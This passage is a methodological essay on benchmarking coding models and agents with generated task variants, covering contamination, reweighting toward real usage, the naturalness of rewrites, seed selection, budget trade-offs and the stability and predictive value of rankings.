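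Writing private templates reduces this dependence on new GitHub issues. While building Turbulence, Honarvar and colleagues tried only a few trivial questions on the models, in case a model learned from the exchanges. This precaution is hard to maintain once an evaluation begins, because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer.

HumanEval_T also uses templates to limit leakage. According to Honarvar and colleagues, Bradbury and More built it by turning HumanEval problems into templates and systematically choosing combinations of values to fill them. The wording of each task changes, but a model that has learned the original problem may still be able to use the same method.

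#### Training on the generator's output

Fresh variants offer little protection if the model has trained on other variants from the same generator. The Turbulence template for adding even numbers between two positions shows why. With values from 0 to 999, it has 500,500 valid pairs of *p1* and *p2*, far more than the benchmark uses. Yet one short program with two gaps solves them all:

```python
sum(x for x in lst[p1:p2 + 1] if x % 2 == 0)
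```

A model could learn this pattern from a few examples. A test for exact copies in the model's training data would then find none, and the model would score high on new values.

Such training need not be an attempt to cheat. Honarvar and colleagues suggest that the failures their method finds could be used as training data. That may be a good way to improve a model, but the same templates can then no longer independently test the improvement.

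An evaluator can detect this kind of preparation by keeping whole templates secret as well as new values. Suppose a model's score rises from 70% to 95% on fresh variants of public templates, but only from 70% to 72% on secret templates of similar difficulty. Most of the improvement is specific to the public templates. If both scores rise to 95%, the model has probably learned something more general. The evaluator should assign templates to the two groups at random so that the groups are comparable before training.

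The same approach works for rewritten repositories, but training on them may have a more useful effect. An agent could learn to trace how a program works when its names are unfamiliar, which would also help with private code. Or it could learn the patterns of one generator, such as that code under `if False:` is always a decoy. Testing the agent with different transformations, on projects absent from its training, would help determine which it learned.

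## How well do generated variants represent the tasks people bring?

A score over variants weights each kind of task by how often the generator produces it, but to describe performance in use, it would have to weight each kind by how often people bring it. These frequencies rarely match, and running more variants does not bring them closer.

### Two sets of weights

Suppose we sort tasks into kinds and let pₖ be the model's success rate on kind *k*. The generator produces kind *k* with probability gₖ. In the target distribution, the mix of real tasks that the claim is about, kind *k* has a share tₖ. Then

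expected score over variants = Σ gₖpₖ

success rate in use = Σ tₖpₖ.

In an invented example, a model solves 40% of boundary cases, such as empty ranges, and 95% of all other tasks. If boundary cases make up 10% of the variants, the model scores 0.10 × 40 + 0.90 × 95 = 89.5%. If they make up only 1% of real tasks, its success rate on those tasks is about 94.5%. The gap of about 5 points is the difference in the share of boundary cases multiplied by the difference in success rates, (0.10 − 0.01) × (95 − 40). The shares would not matter if the model did equally well on both kinds of task.

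Wrong weights can also reverse a ranking. A second model that solves 80% of boundary cases and 91% of other tasks would score 89.9% on the variants, slightly higher than the first model. In use, it would succeed 90.9% of the time, which is much less often than the first model.

In the capture-the-flag experiment, the average score depends heavily on the share of obfuscated versions. Twelve of the 24 versions of each puzzle were obfuscated. Agents solved about 25% of those and 87% of the others, for an average of 56%. If only 5% of the versions had been obfuscated, the same agents would have averaged 84%. A malware analyst may see obfuscated code every day, while most web developers rarely do, so neither average is right for everyone. Honarvar and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting each transformation separately.

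Small programming decisions can set the weights without anyone noticing. For example, two generators can both be described as drawing random numbers of one to three digits. One that picks uniformly from the whole numbers 0 to 999 returns a single digit 1% of the time, while one that first picks the number of digits at random returns a single digit a third of the time.

### Missing tasks and tasks nobody brings

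A generator can misrepresent real use in three ways:

- **Wrong weights:** it produces the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions.
- **Missing tasks:** people bring tasks that it cannot produce.
- **Irrelevant variants:** it produces tasks that nobody would bring.

Missing tasks cause the most uncertainty. Suppose the generator can produce only 70% of real tasks, and the model solves 94.5% of those. If it fails all the missing tasks, its true success rate is 0.70 × 94.5%, or about 66%. If it solves them all, the rate is about 96%. The range is 30 points wide because 30% of the tasks are missing, so testing more variants from the same generator would not narrow it. Only information about the missing tasks can narrow it. For instance, if the evaluator has good reason to think the model solves between 50% and 95% of them, the range shrinks to 81–95%.

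Variants that nobody would bring to the model distort its average score. If they make up a fifth of all variants and the model solves 30% of them, a score that should be 94.5% falls to 81.6%. The evaluator can correct this by leaving them out, but must first decide which ones they are.

### Are odd questions realistic if software asks them?

Honarvar and colleagues concede that a human developer is unlikely to ask the Turbulence question about the elements strictly between index 0 and index 1. But they argue that unusual values are becoming more likely because systems such as code editors increasingly generate prompts that nobody checks. They also accept that real problems from developers might make a more interesting benchmark, but argue that a model must at least manage beginner and intermediate exercises to be useful on those problems. They say their scores apply only to the values they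 chose, and they do not expect the specific findings to carry over to other models or programming languages.

The research for RealSWE provides some evidence on who writes prompts. Kim and colleagues selected 1,589 opening requests to write or debug code from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. All of them appeared as user messages, but language models had written 542 and other tools had inserted or wrapped another 273, so software had shaped 51% of the requests.

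This supports the premise that models often receive prompts from software, but not the conclusion that such prompts contain odd values. Of the 542 requests written by language models, 523 were plans from the coding agent Claude Code. Such a plan usually starts from something a person wants, so there is little reason to expect it to specify an empty range. Prompts that a program builds by filling in a template would be better evidence.

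### Do rewritten programs look like code people write?

Semantics-preserving transformations can produce working code that no programmer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers to judge 1,098 rewrites of code containing 220 real Java bugs. Drawing on interviews with four senior developers, they defined a rewrite as unnatural if it made the code harder to read or broke its conventions. Five developers judged each rewrite, and the table counts it as natural or unnatural only if at least four agreed.

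| What the rewrite changed | Natural | Unnatural | No clear agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 521 | 136 | 197 | 854 |
| Expressions | 94 | 10 | 36 | 140 |
| Statements | 26 | 68 | 10 | 104 |
| All | 641 | 214 | 243 | 1,098 |

Overall, 58% of the rewrites were natural, but only a quarter of those that changed whole statements were. One unnatural rewrite swapped the two branches of an `if` statement whose `else` branch contained another `if`. This moved a chain of conditions inside the first branch, and four of the five developers found the result harder to read.

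Natural rewrites accounted for about half of the fragility that Le-Cong and colleagues measured in seven repair systems, all older than current coding agents. These rewrites made up 58% of all rewrites and 52% of those that changed the quality of a system's repair, for better or worse, so they were only somewhat less likely to change a result than unnatural ones. However, the comparison of systems by robustness changed considerably when the researchers left out the unnatural rewrites.

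The survey used for filtering took about 60 hours of work and cost around $800. Keeping only natural rewrites reduced the number of bugs with a statement-level variant from 71 to 18, so filtering out irrelevant variants can leave many bugs without a variant of that kind. Le-Cong and colleagues tried to automate the judgement of naturalness by measuring how much less predictable the code is to a language model after the rewrite. Given one natural and one unnatural rewrite, their measure ranks the pair correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

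In this study, "natural" means readable and conventional, not common. Developers might accept a `while` loop in place of a `for` loop but rarely make that change themselves. Researchers can therefore use the survey to decide which variants to drop, but not to weight the rest by how common they are.

The experiment with rewritten repositories used mostly unnatural changes. Mahmud and colleagues describe 6 of their 14 transformations as similar to what a developer might do, such as renaming a local variable. The other eight add unnatural code or code with no effect. Each variant combines three transformations chosen at random, so the chance that all three are of the developer-like kind is

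C(6, 3) / C(14, 3) = 20/364, or 5.5%.

The average drop of about 2 points was therefore measured almost entirely on repositories with some code that a human reviewer would probably question. Mahmud and colleagues define a generator limited to the six developer-like transformations but have not run it. Even that generator would rewrite 70% of the suitable places in each selected file, far more than most developers would change without a reason.

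### Real requests and benchmark issues

Evaluators can compare the wording of variants with records of actual use. Kim and colleagues removed messages from software and a few others, which left 718 requests written by people, 427 for bug fixes and 291 for new features. GPT-5.4 labelled the information in each request and in 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

| Information in the text | Real requests (%) | Benchmark tasks (%) |
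|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4 | 73.5 |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the problem | 8.9 | 66.9 |
| Bug fixes: software environment | 3.3 | 25.9 |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9 | 96.1 |

Most real requests (88%) consisted of only a problem statement, sometimes with extras such as links or dates, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. Most real requests (87%) were also casual in style, while 94% of benchmark tasks were formal.

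*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025), had already used patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite benchmark issues as user-style requests. Kim and colleagues point out that these rewrites change several properties at once, so it is hard to tell which one affects the score. RealSWE avoids this problem. Its fixed benchmark contains one variant from each family, sampled to match proportions in SWE-chat. Among bug fixes, 74% of the variants contain only the problem statement and 26% also have extras. One feature request reads: "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

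The sampled requests average 1,417 characters, almost the same as the 1,427 in SWE-chat. However, bug fixes make up 59% of the real requests but only 50% of RealSWE, and RealSWE leaves out the 12% of real requests that contain more detail. The short requests lowered resolve rates by 9.1 points for bug fixes and 3.7 for features, or 6.4 overall. With the real share of bug fixes, the overall drop would be 6.9 points. Including the more detailed requests would reduce that to 6.0 if they caused no drop. The overall drop therefore depends little on these two choices.

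Other differences are harder to correct. SWE-chat contains sessions from developers who agreed to let one tool record them, and their habits may not be typical. Kim and colleagues gave their agents only the opening request of each session. Real users can also answer questions or correct a first attempt, so the drop may be smaller in practice. On the other hand, some tasks from SWE-Bench Pro still came with a separate description of the functions to write, which few users would supply.

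Most importantly, RealSWE rewords the requests but keeps the underlying tasks. These come from 21 open-source repositories, and someone thought each one was worth a detailed report. People who write one-line requests may want smaller changes, or changes to code they have just written themselves.

### How the choice of seed tasks limits a family

Variants usually require about the same work as their seed task, so they can't represent work that no seed covers. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference patches of 2,487 tasks from five Python benchmarks in three respects:

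- **Spread** describes how a change is distributed across files and directories.
- **Novelty** is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines.
- **Centrality** combines how many other parts of the program are linked to the affected code, how often its files have changed recently, and how large and complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed in at least two of the three. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed in all three, although both consist mainly of bug fixes. Some differences follow from how the benchmarks select or create tasks. For example, FeatureBench and FeatBench both describe their tasks as implementing features. FeatureBench removes working code and asks the agent to restore it, so nearly all the lines in its reference patches are additions. FeatBench accepts only changes that neither add nor delete a function.

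The study did not include any company's own work, so it does not show which benchmark is closest to real use. But five benchmarks that differ this much cannot all represent the same team's work.

Evaluators often narrow the selection further by keeping only seeds that models already solve. For the capture-the-flag families, the four models used for selection reliably solved 19 of InterCode's 20 Python puzzles but only 2 of Cybench's 18. Honarvar and colleagues used only solved puzzles because the transformations make puzzles harder, so they would learn little from ones the models already couldn't solve. This is sensible for detecting a drop in scores, but the results then apply to easy puzzles and hardly at all to the rest of Cybench.

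Mahmud and colleagues, who used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved, note that this may raise its score on the originals, but say that their findings concern changes in the resolve rate rather than its level. The size of a change can also depend on the selection, however. Suppose a rewrite reduces the logarithm of the odds of success by 0.5 on every task:

| Success on the original (%) | Success on the variant (%) | Drop (points) |
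|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

The same disturbance lowers the agent's success rate four times as much on a task it solves half the time as on one it nearly always solves. If real rewrites have the same effect, an experiment limited to seeds the agent reliably solves will understate the drop on borderline tasks.

Solved tasks also differ from unsolved ones in the kind of change they require. Across six agent configurations, Shayanfar and colleagues found that successful runs were concentrated on tasks with lower Spread and Centrality. The association was weak to moderate, at 0.14 to 0.35 for the individual measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing solved tasks as seeds therefore tends to favour compact changes to less connected code. A disguised repository may cause more trouble when the agent has to find and edit several distant files, and such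 tasks are likely to be scarce among the seeds.

A selection rule can also favour harder tasks. RealSWE needs seed tasks whose text contains every type of information, so that it can remove each type separately. Only 302 of the 1,229 tasks met this condition. Kim and colleagues added 101 more by filling in missing software environment details from the benchmark's files, and quality checks then reduced the total to 381. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the excluded ones. The selected tasks also had longer reference patches, averaging 134 changed lines, compared with 94 for the excluded tasks. Kim and colleagues correctly conclude that their selection does not favour easy tasks, but the sample is still not representative.

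Another benchmark, DeepSWE, contributed no tasks to the families because only 19 of its 113 tasks had all the necessary information, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those. The families therefore lack long, difficult tasks of this kind, which people may well want to give to an agent.

A better approach is to group the candidate seeds by how often a model solves them and sample from every group. The evaluator can then report the drop for each group, or weight the groups by their real shares to get an overall figure. This takes more runs, and variants of the unsolved tasks will mostly go unsolved too, but it shows how much of the work the result covers.

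### Operational profiles and reweighting

Software testers have a standard way to correct tests that give some tasks too much weight and others too little. *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (Musa, 1993) recommends listing the operations that users perform, estimating how often each occurs, and testing in those proportions. A profile for a coding agent might record that 60% of requests are bug fixes and that a tenth of those involve more than three files.

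Shayanfar and colleagues describe how a team could build a dataset from its own completed changes. For each change, the team keeps the original request, the code before the change, the accepted patch and the tests. It then compares the Spread, Novelty and Centrality of these changes with those of candidate benchmarks. Changes without a usable request or tests should stay on the list as known gaps, because dropping them could make the evaluation easier than the real work. The researchers have not yet tried this procedure in a company.

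An evaluator who has already run the variants can reweight the results instead of running new ones. Each result of kind *k* gets the weight tₖ/gₖ. In the invented example, suppose the generator produced 1,000 variants, 100 of them boundary cases. The model solved 40 of these and 855 of the other 900. Boundary cases get the weight 0.01/0.10 = 0.1 and the others get 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so the reweighted score is

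(40 × 0.1 + 855 × 1.1) / 1,000 = 94.5%.

Reweighting works well here because the generator produced too many boundary cases. Producing too few would be worse. If boundary cases were 1% of variants but half of real tasks, ten variants would determine half of the reweighted score. Even if every variant were independent, that score's standard error would be 7.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the unweighted score. A generator should therefore produce many variants of every kind that might matter, so that weighting can correct the proportions afterward.

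Reweighting also cannot help with missing tasks, because there are no results to reweight. It assumes, too, that the variants of each kind resemble the real tasks of that kind. If most real boundary cases concern the first element of a list and most generated ones concern empty ranges, giving boundary cases the right total weight will still produce the wrong score. RealSWE has a similar weakness, since its requests match real ones in information, style and length but may be for different work.

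The third limit is that usage data records only past requests, which depend on what people thought was worth asking. A team that has learned not to give an agent large changes will have few of them in its logs, even if it would give many to a better agent. An evaluator can allow for this by calculating the score under several plausible profiles. If one model leads under all of them, the choice of model does not depend on the exact weights.

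### The case for unrealistic variants

Estimating how often a model succeeds requires weighting variants by how common they are in real use, but finding out how it fails does not. Someone testing a program with Hypothesis rarely asks whether a user would enter the list that made it fail. The failure shows that the program has a fault, and the tester can then work out whether the fault affects ordinary inputs.

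The same reasoning applies to Turbulence, including the question on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistook the first two values in a list for the ends of a range. The wording is unusual, but a person might reasonably want the positive numbers among the first two elements, so an evaluator could ask for them in ordinary words. If the model makes the same mistake, the odd variant has exposed a problem that matters in use. Otherwise, the fault may be limited to wording that nobody uses.

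Le-Cong and colleagues object that developers may waste effort on failures with little practical importance. For example, in an earlier study they cite, developers gave variants from a well-known adversarial method an average naturalness rating of only 1.86 out of 5. Following up each failure on realistic tasks reduces this risk but takes extra work.

Rare cases can also deserve attention because failures on them do more damage. In the invented example, boundary cases are 1% of real tasks and the model fails 60% of them, so they account for about 11% of all its failures. If each of these failures does 20 times as much damage as an ordinary one, they account for 71% of the total damage. In security, an attacker may choose the input, so the frequency of a case in ordinary use poorly predicts how often it will occur in an attack.

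When a generator searches for variants that make a model fail, the useful results are the distinct faults and the conditions that trigger them. The percentage of variants failed mostly reflects how intensively the generator searched for failures. It estimates performance in use only if the evaluator can justify the weights given to the variants.

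## Do variants improve a capability estimate more than other uses of the same budget?

Instead of generating variants, an evaluator could spend the same money on more runs of the original tasks, more independent tasks, or newly collected tasks from real projects. The best choice depends on what "more reliable" means. It can mean any of four things:

1. The score repeats. A second evaluation of the same model gives about the same result.
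2. The score separates models. A real difference between two models stands out from chance.
3. The score keeps their order. Another set of tasks ranks the models in the same way.
4. The score predicts. Models that do better on the benchmark also do better on tasks outside it.

A benchmark can pass some of these tests and fail others. If every model solves every task, the score is perfectly repeatable but doesn't distinguish between models. If some models have memorised more solutions than others, the score may be repeatable and distinguish between them but still predict poorly.

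### Which errors each option reduces

| Use of the budget | Errors it reduces | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| More runs on the same tasks | Luck of single runs | Choice of tasks, contamination, mismatch with real work |
| Generated variants | Luck of single runs, quirks of one wording or value, memorised answers | Choice of seed tasks, mismatch with real work |
| More independent tasks | All chance errors | Contamination if the tasks are public, mismatch with real work |
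| Newly collected real tasks | All chance errors, memorised solutions, perhaps some of the mismatch | Bias in which tasks get collected, familiarity with the project |

LiveCodeBench keeps adding new self-contained programming problems. *SWE-rebench* (2025) keeps adding tasks from GitHub issues and runs every model in the same simple scaffold with the same prompts. Collecting such tasks can take little manual work. The automated pipeline of *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) produced 32,079 tasks from 3,617 repositories in 20 languages without manual verification. But the audit of SWE-Bench Pro found so many faulty tasks that an evaluator should probably also budget for checking new ones.

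Writing new tasks is one of the more expensive options. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), engineers wrote 100 new tasks for codebases they knew, each with its own reference solution and grading software, and a senior engineer checked every task.

### An example at equal cost

Suppose an evaluator has 100 tasks and a budget equivalent to 2,000 runs. Generating and checking a variant uses as much of the budget as one run. The variances are the same as in the earlier invented example: 0.06 between families, 0.03 between variants and 0.0444 between runs. The table gives the standard error for a claim about all tasks of the same kind.

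| Use of the budget | Design | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 100 tasks, 1 run each | 3.7 |
| More runs | 100 tasks, 20 runs each | 3.0 |
| Variants | 100 families, 10 variants each, 1 run per variant | 2.6 |
| New tasks that cost 10 runs each | 272 tasks, 1 run each | 2.2 |
| New tasks that cost 50 runs each | 137 tasks, 1 run each | 3.1 |

Variants again improve the estimate more than repeated runs do for the same budget, and they improve it more than new tasks do once a new task costs more than about 18 runs. If a run costs a tenth of a cent, as it might for a short function, 18 runs cost about two cents, and nobody can write and check a new task for that. If an agent's run costs $20, 18 runs cost $360, which may well be enough for a new task. Variants are therefore better value for short programming questions than for long agent tasks.

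Measurements on expert-written tasks also favour adding tasks over adding runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. The margin of error was 3.3 to 5.5 points from the choice of tasks and 0.4 to 1.9 points from variation between runs. For each model, the task margin was two to ten times the run margin. Even when it was only twice as large, unlimited runs would narrow the overall interval by at most about 13%, while doubling the number of tasks would narrow it by 29%. The study had no variants, so it cannot show how much they would have helped.

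An evaluator who does add runs can use them more efficiently by giving more to tasks with erratic results. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) reports that this lowered the variance from repeated runs by 12.8% to 33.6% on average, compared with giving every task the same number of runs. That makes the corresponding margin of error 7% to 19% smaller.

### How much do identical runs differ?

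A change in score on variants means little unless it exceeds the differences between identical runs, which can be large. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a scaffold and a model 52 times each on one task, in which the agent had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a delayed flight as riskier than a punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

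The highest and lowest average scores among the six pairings differed by 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, so a single run was weak evidence of which pairing was better. In comparisons of two scaffolds on the same model with three runs each, the weaker scaffold scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, an evaluator needs about

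runs of each pairing = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

By this calculation, detecting the differences that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka observed between scaffolds on two related models takes 39 to 113 runs. Detecting the benefit of replacing the model with a larger one takes about 21 runs.

Running each of 52 variants of the flight task once would average out the noise between runs as well as running the original 52 times, and would also show whether a ranking holds for other data. But a comparison based on three variants would be no more trustworthy than one based on three runs. Averaging over many different tasks also reduces this noise, so a whole benchmark needs fewer runs per task than this single-task experiment did.

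Scores vary noticeably between runs even on benchmarks with many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. The average drop on rewritten repositories was also about 2 points, which a single run could easily miss or exaggerate.

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on making 32 scientific programs run faster. Across identical runs, two agents' scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. Rankings from identical rounds agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.79 to 0.86. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 7% to 11% of pairs switched order even though the tasks were the same. If a ranking on variants agrees with the original ranking at τ = 0.8,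 chance alone may explain the disagreement.

Grading can also add noise, but usually less. In *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), three models each built six web applications five times. Between 74% and 93% of the variance came from differences between the applications, and the rest came from regrading the same application. Regrading old answers is therefore a poor substitute for new runs.

### Separating models

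New tasks have less of an advantage when the aim is to compare two models. If the models are similar, comparing their results task by task cancels most of the variation between tasks, but not the random variation between runs of the same task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that in such paired comparisons, the variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between tasks.

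In the paper's HumanEval example, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores that both answered the same questions. Pairing the results lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. More runs may therefore be the best use of the budget, because they reduce the largest source of error and require no new problems or tests.

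However, more runs cannot help on tasks that both models always solve or always fail. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' published results on SWE-bench Verified from 2023 to 2025. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 of the 500 tasks and all failed another 51, leaving 164 tasks to distinguish them. Among the top thirty, the study could not distinguish the two agents in any of the 29 pairs with adjacent ranks.

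Variants of those 336 unanimous tasks would distinguish the agents only if some of the results changed. This is a reason to make variants harder, but harder variants no longer measure only a model's consistency.

More tasks may help more. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, the same statistical test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. But the agents there also differed far more in ability, with scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the extra tasks explain only part of the improvement.

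How many tasks an evaluator can drop to make room for variants also depends on how close the competitors are. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results with only some of the tasks revealed, to find how many were needed to reach the full benchmark's conclusion about which of two agents was better. The criteria were few errors and at most a quarter of comparisons undecided. On AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, so replacing many of its tasks with variants would leave many comparisons undecided.

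The closest thing to a comparison of equal numbers of generated and hand-written tasks comes from customer service. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in an airline's service agent and counted a defect as detected if the pass rate fell significantly and by more than 10 points. The 50 hand-written tasks detected none of the defects. The full set of 90 generated tasks detected one, but random subsets of 50 generated tasks did not reliably detect any.

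Most of the defects affected too few tasks to move the average much. For example, removing the tool for cancelling reservations lowered the pass rate by 67 points on the 12 generated tasks that involved it, but by only 8 points on all 90. Anyone looking for a specific weakness may learn more from separate results for each family than from more tasks of either kind. Yadav's experiment is small, with one example of each defect and one run per task.

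### Do generated tasks keep the order of models?

*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a collection of problems that GPT-4 created from HumanEval. Five sets of 100 problems changed the task, for instance by adding requirements, making a subtle alteration or combining two problems. Two more sets only reworded the original text. Xia and colleagues checked every problem by hand and tested 51 models, all now obsolete. Scores on the changed tasks were 39.4% lower on average, with losses for individual models ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%.

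Rankings changed little across the whole field, although Xia and colleagues describe the changes as drastic. For 50 of the 51 models, the published scores give a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.96 between HumanEval and the average of the five changed sets, where 1 would mean an identical order. Among the ten best models on HumanEval, the correlation is only 0.73. However, seven of these ten scored between 73.8% and 78.0% on HumanEval, each with a standard error of more than 3 points, so their original order was not reliable.

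The changed tasks spread the leading models further apart. The top five differed by less than 10% on HumanEval and by more than 20% on EvoEval. But EvoEval's changed sets had three times as many problems, most of them harder, so the comparison was not at equal budget. Generated tasks may also favour some models. WizardCoder-1.1 rose from tenth place to fifth, and Xia and colleagues suggest that it did well on the harder problems partly because it was trained on problems made more complex in a similar way.

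Later studies found larger reversals. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025), the three Qwen2.5-Coder models ranked by size on the original CodeNet tasks, largest first. One combination of rewrites moved the middle model to the top, and another put the smallest first and the largest last. The paper suggests contamination as a cause. The rewrites may also have distorted the tasks, and the change in order alone doesn't show which ranking is right.

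*Dynamic Benchmarking of Reasoning Capabilities in Code Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It reports that its generated problems still reflected the reasoning ability of deliberately contaminated models. This is evidence that variants offer a benefit that extra runs of the original tasks cannot.

The agreement also depends on how the tasks are generated. *BenchBench* (2026) had several language models design whole benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with a reference ranking. Agreement was stable in some settings, but in others, ambiguous questions and tasks that separated the models poorly reduced it. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, rewriting repositories had little effect on the ranking by success rate but produced unstable rankings by robustness. Yu and colleagues found that even adding better tests to existing tasks can change a ranking.

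Using real tasks does not guarantee a stable ranking either. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared eight agents on two benchmarks that test whether agents can make real repositories run faster. The order of the agents differed between the benchmarks in 9 of the 28 pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.36. This was partly because one benchmark's scoring rule gave an agent's ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight.

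### Do scores predict success on other tasks?

No published study appears to have tested whether scores over families of variants predict success on unseen real tasks better than scores on fixed items do. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks that AI companies use to present their latest models. They conclude that broad claims about ability would need evidence on what the scores predict and how stable they are.

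The available evidence is indirect. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tried to predict how ten models would rank on SWE-bench Verified after further training. Scores on small, self-contained code benchmarks did not predict the later ranking, but measures computed from records of agents working on another repository benchmark correlated strongly with the later scores. Adding many variants of a small programming exercise would make its score more precise, but the exercise still would not test repository work.

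*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) found a better match between a self-contained benchmark and agent tasks. Scores on questions about data structures had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with SWE-bench scores. The paper compared only six models, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.99. If the models differ widely in ability, almost any reasonable benchmark will rank them in a similar order.

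A precise score can still be a poor predictor. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also tested the finished programs on a million flights from the following year. There, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code, although the first measurement had also used a million flights. Testing on more flights from the original year could not have revealed this loss.

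Benchmark scores also differ from results in real repositories. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites an acceptance rate of 35% to 64% for 456,000 code changes that agents proposed there, compared with scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. This gap does not measure how well the benchmark predicts acceptance, because the tasks and agents differed, and maintainers may reject a correct change for other reasons.

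### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test needs a large held-out set of real tasks that were not used to build any of the benchmarks. The tasks could be a random sample of recent changes from many projects, completed after every model in the study was trained. Each agent would attempt all of them. With 1,000 tasks and one run each, an agent that solves half would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

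The researchers would then take one set of seed tasks and spend the same extra amount on each of four options: more runs, variants, more independent tasks of the same kind, and newly collected real tasks. This amount would cover writing, checking and grading as well as the runs. The newly collected tasks should come from different projects than the held-out ones, so that this option doesn't have an unfair advantage.

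For each option, the researchers would fit a simple rule that converts benchmark scores into held-out success rates, using all agents but one, and then predict the remaining agent's rate. Repeating this for all A agents gives

prediction error = √[(1/A) × Σₐ (predicted rateₐ − actual rateₐ)²].

The option with the lowest error would be the best use of the budget for prediction. The researchers should hold out agents built on related models together, since prediction would be too easy if the fitting data included a closely related agent. They should also include many agents of similar ability and repeat the experiment with different random sets of seeds to check that the result does not depend on one selection.

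*Agent psychometrics* (2026) offers a more detailed way to make the predictions. It estimates each agent's ability and each task's difficulty, and can predict success on held-out tasks from the tasks' features. With this method, the experiment could also show the kinds of task for which variants help.

Running the experiment with both old public seeds and new private ones would help explain any advantage of variants. If variants improved prediction only with the old seeds, their main benefit would probably be protection against memorised answers. If they improved it with the new seeds too, testing a model on several versions of a task would be useful even without contamination.
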